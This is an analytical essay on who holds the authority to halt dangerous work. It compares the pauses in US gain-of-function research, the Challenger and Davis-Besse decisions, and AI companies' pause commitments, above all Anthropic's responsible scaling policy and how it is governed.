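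The pause had no end date. NIH said it would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had finished, as quoted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. The process included advice from the same biosecurity board and a formal study of risks and benefits.

The risk estimates available to the study varied widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of an accidental pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did this work with a dangerous flu virus. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Multiplying even the two lowest figures gives an expected toll of 200 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier calculated that his Rotterdam laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

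Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is equivalent to once in 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Fouchier knew his own safeguards far better than his critics did, and he assumed they reduced the risk at each step, but he also wanted to continue the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such project at stake, but they relied on accident rates from other laboratories, which may have had weaker safeguards. Because the gap was so wide, the decision depended almost entirely on whose estimate officials believed. If Fouchier was right, lowering the stopping threshold from 5% to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%, would have made no difference.

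The pause allowed exceptions for work that an agency head considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. It initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. The exemptions reduced the number of projects stopped unnecessarily, but the agency that granted them had also chosen to fund the projects.

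NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. A federal panel would now review the riskiest proposals and advise the funding agency, which would decide whether to fund them. Only a handful of projects reached the panel. In 2018 the government approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier under this system, and the public learned of it in 2019 from a report in *Science*.

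### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

A stricter policy for this research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy.

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required officials to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also required them to suspend funding for such research elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready, which was due in 120 days. The order covered research that could have "significant societal consequences" and could lead to at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful,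 more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

Two days later, in the first *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work. On 18 June it began the terminations and suspensions with a second *Implementation Update* (2025) and gave universities until 30 June to search their own projects for anything it had missed. The executive order allowed exceptions, which agency heads were to report to the White House, but NIH said it would accept no requests for them.

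By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, which it said had killed 1.3 million people the previous year. NIH had flagged twelve of those because they might make the bacterium resistant to drugs or harder to detect. The organisation said most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or hides from the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken it.

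Many people helped choose the projects, but a senior official made the final decision. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. He also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards that it might suspend.

The ALLHAT sponsor also overrode its monitoring committee in favour of caution, but only after a second group of experts had reviewed the data. Nobody has reported a similar review of the tuberculosis studies. An official in Memoli's position has the outsider's usual bias towards caution, since he would suffer little from adding a harmless project to the list.

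The American Society for Microbiology protested to NIH on 29 July on behalf of 40 organisations. It wrote that the stop-work orders covered experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and that there were disagreements within and between agencies about what the executive order meant (ASM, 2025). The signatories represent the people who lost funding, so they had a strong interest in objecting, but the reported findings of NIH's own reviewers support them on at least some of the projects.

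People who wanted strict limits were unhappy too. The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The delay left the suspended researchers unable to restart, because nobody had written down what they had to show.

### The policy in force in late 2026

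The White House released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules centred on a limited list of microbes, whereas this one is based on the possible consequences of an experiment with any microbe.

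The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban now covers work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, even if the researcher doesn't intend it. If a project has only the potential to produce one, an agency may fund it after a new federal review body confirms that the ban doesn't apply.

The policy calls this review body independent and "third-party", but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest. The body has 90 days to review a project, or 30 in urgent cases, and its recommendation to the agency that wants to fund the work is again only advisory. A bill in the U.S. Senate would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board and require agencies to get its approval before funding high-risk work.

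Universities must also set up a new internal review group of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee but doesn't require it, although NIH has required biosafety committees to have outside members since 1978.

Once an experiment is running, the scientist in charge is the first person who has to stop it. If the work may meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must halt it immediately and tell the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise or report the danger may lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

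The scientist who decides whether to report a dangerous result has a stake in the experiment, and federal money can't support the work if the report turns out to be right. Suppose a scientist would lose two years of work by reporting. A scientist who hid the result and got caught would lose the same two years and face a five-year ban, for a total of seven. Based on self-interest alone, the scientist does better by staying quiet if the chance of getting caught is below two in seven, or about 29%. The federal review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that their projects pose no such danger. Because those audits check proposals, they might not catch an unexpected result in the laboratory a year later.

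Most scientists aren't this calculating, and colleagues can report a hidden result. Reports from technicians and other lab staff could be a better safeguard than the audits. The policy gives them some incentive to come forward by tying compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government. People who sue over a violation under that law can receive a share of the money the government recovers.

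The policy has large gaps. It doesn't ban purely computational research, including software for designing new organisms, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. It also doesn't cover laboratories that receive no federal money, though a university that receives any must report such research regardless of who pays for it. According to the policy, stopping all of this work in the United States would need a new law.

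In NIH's *Announcement* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy groundbreaking because it was the first explicit ban on such research. Microbiologists' objections hadn't changed much in a year. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect and treat disease. In Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), other infectious-disease experts warned that restricting well-regulated research could leave the country less ready for an outbreak. Whether they are right depends on how broadly officials read "substantial risk", and the tuberculosis suspensions are a reason to worry that they will read it too broadly.

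NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, kept the suspended projects paused under the new policy until agencies had published detailed guidance and set up the review body. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to create their internal groups, and a flagged project can't go forward without one. If a university takes all of that time and the federal review then takes its full 90 days, a project that NIH suspended in July 2025 will have waited 21 months without anyone missing a deadline in the new policy.

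## The Challenger launch and the Davis-Besse reactor

People had months or years to argue about the halts in biology. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had about thirteen hours to prevent the launch of *Challenger*. They warned that flying was dangerous, but they had no power to stop the countdown, and seven astronauts died. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the power to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. It drafted a shutdown order, then let the reactor run for almost seven weeks past the deadline it had set. Plant staff later found that less than half an inch of steel was holding back the reactor's cooling water.

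### A known weakness in the boosters

Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. On some flights hot gas had worn away part of the first ring or blown soot past it. In 1982 NASA classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that seal damage had led to a formal constraint on launches in July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row.

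Launch approval passed up a chain. Contractors certified their hardware to project managers such as Mulloy. Above them were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters and chaired the final review. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Thiokol certified *Challenger*'s boosters on 9 January without mentioning the seals.

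### The teleconference

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard the forecast on the afternoon of the 27th. In a first call with NASA at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol said the launch should wait until noon or later. The main call began at 8:45 p.m.

The engineers thought cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, later compared the problem to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F, and soot had blackened the grease between the rings almost a third of the way around one joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

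Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern. The data to quantify it existed, but nobody on the call presented a comparison of all the earlier flights, including those with undamaged seals. The commission later made that comparison and found damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty warmer ones.

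George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, also declined to recommend a launch. For a few minutes, Thiokol's advice therefore blocked the launch, and the company only had to stand by it.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. Witnesses remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the commission that the quotation was out of context, though he accepted that he might have used some of those words. He had a point, because waiting until the afternoon would have delayed the launch by a few hours, but a permanent 53°F limit could have ruled out launches for much of every winter. Managers will resist even a short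 halt if they expect it to lead to a lasting restriction.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained the danger again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice-president then decided among themselves. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would hold if the first didn't.

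At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that NASA's comments hadn't made much difference to him.

### Who had to prove what

A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. This time, Lund told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly noticed the reversal during the call, but Lund said it took him several days.

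Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the fatal flight, so no engineer could have proved that they would all fail.

Asking for proof of failure raises the stopping threshold from 1% in the earlier example to close to 100%, which is reasonable only if losing a shuttle and its crew is about as bad as a delay. Asking for proof of safety would stop every launch, because no rocket launch is certain to be safe. The engineers' 53°F limit avoided both extremes by allowing flights within the range of past experience and requiring anyone who wanted to go outside it to explain why that was safe.

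### Why the launch officials didn't hear

After the first call, Reinartz's deputy advised him to warn Aldrich that Thiokol might recommend a delay. Reinartz decided not to. Around 11:30 that night he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich, but talked about ice on the launch pad and the ships waiting to collect the boosters. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals a matter for his own level and thought the call with Thiokol had settled it.

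Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call ended. NASA's managers told him that the decision wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his worries in an advisory capacity. At 5 a.m. Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that they had resolved a concern about cold. Lucas wasn't in the chain that approved launches, and he didn't tell anyone in it.

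Another warning came between 7 and 9 a.m., when a team checking for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster. No launch rule covered surface temperature, so the team didn't report the reading. A joint in that part of the booster leaked at lift-off, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later.

Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said they wouldn't have launched if they had, though that is easy to say after a disaster, and those officials had a schedule to keep too. The managers who wanted to launch had also decided whether the evidence against it was worth passing on, so the officials with formal authority to stop the launch never had to choose whether to go ahead despite the objection.

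### What NASA built afterwards

After *Challenger*, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, but much of the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing another seven people. The investigators found that engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

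The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every waiver, and determine what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Each of those powers would have mattered in 1986. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived the launch constraint on his own boosters. His project had also classified O-ring erosion as not an anomaly, so reports of it were never passed up through the normal system.

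NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with budgets separate from those of the projects they oversee. They can refuse to agree to a risk, and a disagreement can go up to the administrator, who can override them. That happened in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might come off again. Unlike Moore in 1986, the administrator, Michael Griffin, knew about the objections when he overrode them. He decided to launch partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went safely.

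### Starliner

In 2024 the contractor and NASA took the opposite sides. In June, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters, and for a time full control of its movement, while carrying two astronauts to the space station. Boeing wanted to bring them home in it, but NASA announced on 24 August, 79 days after the failures, that Starliner would return empty. Central Florida Public Media (2026) says NASA and Boeing made this decision together, but NASA's statement, which NASA Watch (2026) reprinted, attributes it to NASA alone.

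The capsule landed safely in September, but another part of its propulsion system failed on the way down, leaving it with fewer backup thrusters than it should have had. NASASpaceflight (2026) takes this as proof that the decision was correct. The failure is good evidence that the risk was real, though the astronauts would probably have survived if they had been on board. If NASA had waited for a failure that was certain to kill them, it would have applied the same standard that Lund faced.

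Stopping was much easier here than it would have been for *Challenger*, because the astronauts had a safe place to wait and SpaceX could bring them home, which it did in March 2025. The decision still went badly in some ways. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, which reported a year later. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said that arguments over how to return the crew had "deteriorated into unprofessional conduct", according to Michigan Public (2026). He also blamed schedule pressure and decision fatigue after more than 30 launch attempts.

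NASA wanted a second company able to carry astronauts, which gave it a reason to keep Starliner going. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that NASA has now put the flight in the same category of accident as *Challenger* and *Columbia*. NASA initially declared no mishap, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category. According to EarthSky, Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that choice, and that the office in charge of Starliner had initially investigated itself. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, he said support for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds".

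NASA made a cautious decision about Starliner's crew while playing down how serious the spacecraft's failure had been. The agency will not fly astronauts on Starliner again until engineers understand and fix the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the investigators' recommendations. As of February 2026, nobody had found the root cause of the thruster failures.

### The order to close Davis-Besse

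The NRC was in a stronger position than Thiokol's engineers, because it could order a reactor to close and its staff already believed Davis-Besse had a problem. The reactor had a steel lid about six inches thick, with 69 nozzles passing through it. In early 2001 another plant found cracks around the circumference of some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could shoot the nozzle out and the reactor would lose cooling water. On 3 August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to shut down and inspect by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait.

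FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait until it refuelled on 30 March 2002. It cited the cost, the winter electricity supply, a shortage of specialists and equipment, and the extra radiation that inspectors would receive. But all six other American reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and FirstEnergy itself estimated that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. The plant's licence allowed no such leaks and required the operators to shut down within 30 hours of identifying one. Because no leak had been confirmed, the two sides negotiated for months, even though both thought one likely.

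*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, traces what happened to the shutdown order. On 16 November the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft of the order, with a note calling operation beyond 31 December without an inspection "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft reached the five commissioners on 21 November.

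The commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be more dangerous in early January than on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, because they had picked the date to give plants five months to plan. Any deadline for a slowly growing risk is open to this objection, but the objection doesn't make the risk any smaller. The inspector general thought the argument had distracted staff from their own conclusion that they couldn't be reasonably sure the plant was safe.

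On about 27 November an NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, the earliest date its new fuel could arrive. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler, at 598°F instead of 605°F, and assign a control-room operator to respond to an accident. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing". After accepting the offer, the agency learned that the operator would also have other duties.

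Between 12 and 16 staff members met on 28 November to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people voted for the order. For the second vote, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone thought a nozzle would come out, or some other serious accident would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The head of the reactor office spoke to the three dissenters, who said they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC dropped the order.

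The second question shifted the burden of proof much as the *Challenger* call had. Staff first asked whether the plant could show that it was safe, but ended by asking whether anybody expected a disaster within seven weeks. The agency estimated the chance of a nozzle coming loose at about 1 in 50 per year, or roughly 1 in 400 over the extra weeks. That risk is small, but it might still be too high for a nuclear reactor.

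### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse closed on 16 February 2002. In March FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor's lid and found a cavity the size of a pineapple beneath it. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the carbon steel. Only the thin stainless-steel lining was left. It was never meant to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The reactor stayed closed for two years.

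The signal-to-halt time was about three months from the draft order, or six and a half months from the August request. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified an earlier warning. The NRC's inspector at the plant had seen rust and boric acid on the lid during the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000. The delay was nearly two years counted from then. The inspector hadn't recognised what the deposits meant, much as OpenAI's engineers failed to recognise their own early warning in 2026.

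### Cost and proof

The inspector general concluded that the delay was driven "in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy money. He also found that the NRC seemed to have adopted an unofficial rule that it needed absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the legal standard was only a lack of reasonable assurance of safety. One senior official told him that lawsuits were a burden, so the agency tried to prepare for a guaranteed win. The fear of a lawsuit turned out to be unnecessary. FirstEnergy's president said he had told the NRC, before the draft reached the commissioners, that he would close the plant voluntarily if the agency's experts weren't convinced, and that a phone call would be enough.

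GAO described the demand for proof as a Catch-22, because the NRC thought it needed a confirmed leak to justify a shutdown but couldn't confirm a leak until the plant was shut down. The agency had no specific guidance for deciding when to close a plant, so it had used its rules for changing a plant's licence. In 28 years it had ordered just one operating plant to close, in 1987, after inspectors found control-room staff asleep. GAO found no records that supported or refuted the inspector general's claim about money, since the NRC had kept no minutes of the meeting where it made the decision and took a year to write down its reasons.

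The two agencies also disagreed about the risk estimate. The NRC multiplied the 1-in-50 yearly chance of a nozzle accident by a 1-in-370 chance that the accident would damage the reactor's core, which gave 1 in 18,500 per year. That was above the increase of 1 in 100,000 at which the agency would normally refuse a licence change. The NRC (2004) replied that it had only ever considered seven weeks of extra operation, which brought the figure down to about 1 in 200,000.

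Counting only the seven weeks seems fair. But GAO pointed to separate NRC guidance for relaxing a plant's operating limits, which suggested a maximum of 1 in 2 million. The estimate was ten times that, and it left out corrosion. GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have expected some corrosion because French plants had already had it.

### The regulator's reply

Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, answered the inspector general for all the commissioners. The commissioners accepted only that staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that staff had considered cost only after satisfying themselves about safety, and that the August request had always allowed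 plants to argue for a later date. He had no doubt that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy hadn't made its case.

His best argument was that the nozzle cracks fell within the range his staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity, and he called judging the decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The NRC later added that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion.

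Meserve was right that a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Considering cost wasn't wrong in itself either, since a regulator that ignores cost will stop too much. But he treated the shutdown only as protection against a danger the staff already understood, when shutting down was also the only way to find out what else was wrong. There was good reason to look, because the plant had probably broken its licence conditions and its owner couldn't produce clear photographs of the lid.

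How much the extra weeks mattered depends on how fast the cavity grew. GAO thought it had probably taken several years to form, in which case waiting changed little. In 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute. It concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, much of it may have appeared after the deadline. The company had money at stake in that conclusion, which contradicted its own earlier report.

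FirstEnergy had also supplied much of the evidence behind the extension. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid. The NRC still rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that plants had closed many times under them without a formal order. That reasonably explains why there was only one order in 28 years, but it doesn't help with a case like Davis-Besse, which the agency described as one for its most senior managers to judge.

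### Workers who may stop the job

Neither Boisjoly nor the NRC's three dissenters could order a halt on their own. Some hazardous industries now give every worker that power, called stop-work authority, and American regulators have required it on offshore oil platforms since 2013.

There are few good figures on how often workers use their authority to stop work, because companies can't easily count the jobs that should have been stopped but weren't. In a survey that Ragain and colleagues described in the magazine *Drilling Contractor* in 2011, employees said they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. People tend to overstate their good behavior in such surveys, so the true rate may be lower. Speaking to a colleague is also much easier than halting a whole operation. The 3% of unstable landings that pilots abandon is a better measure of what people do when stopping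 is disruptive and the rule is clear.

Fear of punishment is one reason people may not stop unsafe work. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop work, but in a survey a few weeks before the 2010 blowout, 46% of those questioned thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Davis-Besse had a programme to protect employees who raised concerns, but the NRC later found weaknesses in it. In one case, a worker who worried about breathing in boric acid while repairing an air conditioner didn't get a respirator.

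Other people stay quiet because they think the decision belongs to somebody else. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had his say and would never take away management's right to decide after hearing from an engineer. He left the room that night feeling "badly defeated", but he also believed he had done everything he could to stop the launch.

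## Who can pause a model under AI companies' own policies

Most AI companies' safety policies leave the final decision on whether to pause a model to management, as Boisjoly thought was right. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed training its next model.

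### The promise of 2023

Anthropic borrowed the structure of its responsible scaling policy from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level was a set of protections against misuse and theft. A model that became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed the next level up. Anthropic's announcement said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's work on the subject, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

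A promise like this can offset an invested decider's private stake. If breaking a public promise means a reputational loss of 40 for the decider, that loss cancels the private stake of 40 in the earlier example, and the stopping threshold falls from 5% back to 1%. The decision can stay inside the company, provided outsiders can tell when the company has broken its promise.

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, when any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people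 still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

The policy did change what the company built. To meet the third safety level, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on that level's protections in May 2025, before it was sure that its model needed them. But on 14 May it had narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft, and that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That may well be right, but the company still relaxed part of a requirement in the same month it had to meet it.

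### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting it. The policy's thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need next were more than any company could put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

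If a company can end a pause only by doing something impossible, the pause is permanent. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would defeat the purpose.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which is a bigger problem for supporters of fixed triggers. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. That made it harder for Anthropic to continue, but it also gave the company an incentive not to declare that the threshold had been crossed. FirstEnergy had a similar incentive not to find a leak at Davis-Besse.

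### The competition argument

The reason Anthropic emphasised most was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

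In its weak form, the argument is that a company that pauses alone achieves nothing. Suppose five companies can each run a dangerous project worth 10, and there is a 10% chance of harm of 1,000 if any of them goes ahead, no matter how many do. If all five stop, they give up 50 and avoid an expected harm of 100. A company that stops alone gives up 10 and prevents nothing. All five can therefore calculate correctly and carry on, even though together they would be better off if they all stopped.

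The strong form of the argument against pausing alone is that it makes things worse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, used illustrative numbers to argue that if Anthropic developing very advanced AI quickly has about an 80% chance of going well, and somebody else developing it has only about a 60% chance, then dropping out is a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible.

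The case for continuing then depends on the gap between 80 and 60, and the people estimating that gap want to continue. The leaders of every AI company probably think they are more careful than their rivals. If they all believe in a gap like this, they will all keep going, and most of them will be wrong about it.

Critics also dispute the assumption that rivals' behaviour is fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race when it races to stay ahead. If so, stopping would prevent more harm than calculated above, because the other companies would feel less pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he concedes that a company can also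 do this to some extent from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real, but they object that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to solve the problem for everyone. In their view, publishing a finding that the risk is unacceptable while carrying on won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Still, they are fairly positive about version 3.0, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and think it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, because many people had relied on the promise when making important decisions.

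Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause that depends on safeguards nobody knows how to build, and much weaker against a halt of a few weeks. OpenAI remained one of the leading companies after its two short training pauses in 2026.

### Who decides under version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

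Anthropic makes the main decisions through a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts assess the dangers and write a draft, which colleagues check for weaknesses. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about developing or releasing models. They then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer.

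The Responsible Scaling Officer could be a useful check on the chief executive, but the same person approves decisions to develop or release models, proposes changes to the policy and receives many of the complaints about breaches of it. Employees can complain to somebody else, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic, so they had about as much to lose from a halt as anyone.

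The board and the trust have a veto only when Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals are creating similar risks anyway. Both must then approve the Risk Report. A veto makes sense here because this is the argument that people with a stake in going ahead are most likely to overrate. But the policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer think their safeguards are good enough without that argument, they don't need anyone else's approval.

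Timing weakens the veto further. A Risk Report doesn't accompany each new model, and it may cover models that managers have already decided to use inside the company. The board might refuse to approve a report months after employees started using the model it describes. For a model that Anthropic considers significantly more dangerous than its predecessors, the policy requires a separate published analysis within 30 days, but not a vote.

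Anthropic must commission at least one outside review if a report covers a model above its threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticise the report and the company's redactions, but they must keep trade secrets confidential and can't delay anything. Anthropic says it would like reviews to finish before the board sees the report, and may require that later.

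The trust has a stronger power outside the policy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as part of selling its shares to the public, states that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could in principle change who makes the decisions, though this is a slow way to stop a training run. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust if employees join them.

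The trust does well on pay but less well on access to evidence, two of the four tests of independence. It gets regular briefings from the company and can demand an outside review, but unlike a trial's monitoring committee, it doesn't see results as they come in.

### The commitment to delay when in the lead

Anthropic kept part of its old promise in an appendix. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model above the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Pausing then wouldn't put a competitor ahead, so the competition argument against pausing doesn't apply. Anthropic also commits to delay if competitors do have such models and all of them have strong safeguards, until its own safeguards are at least as good.

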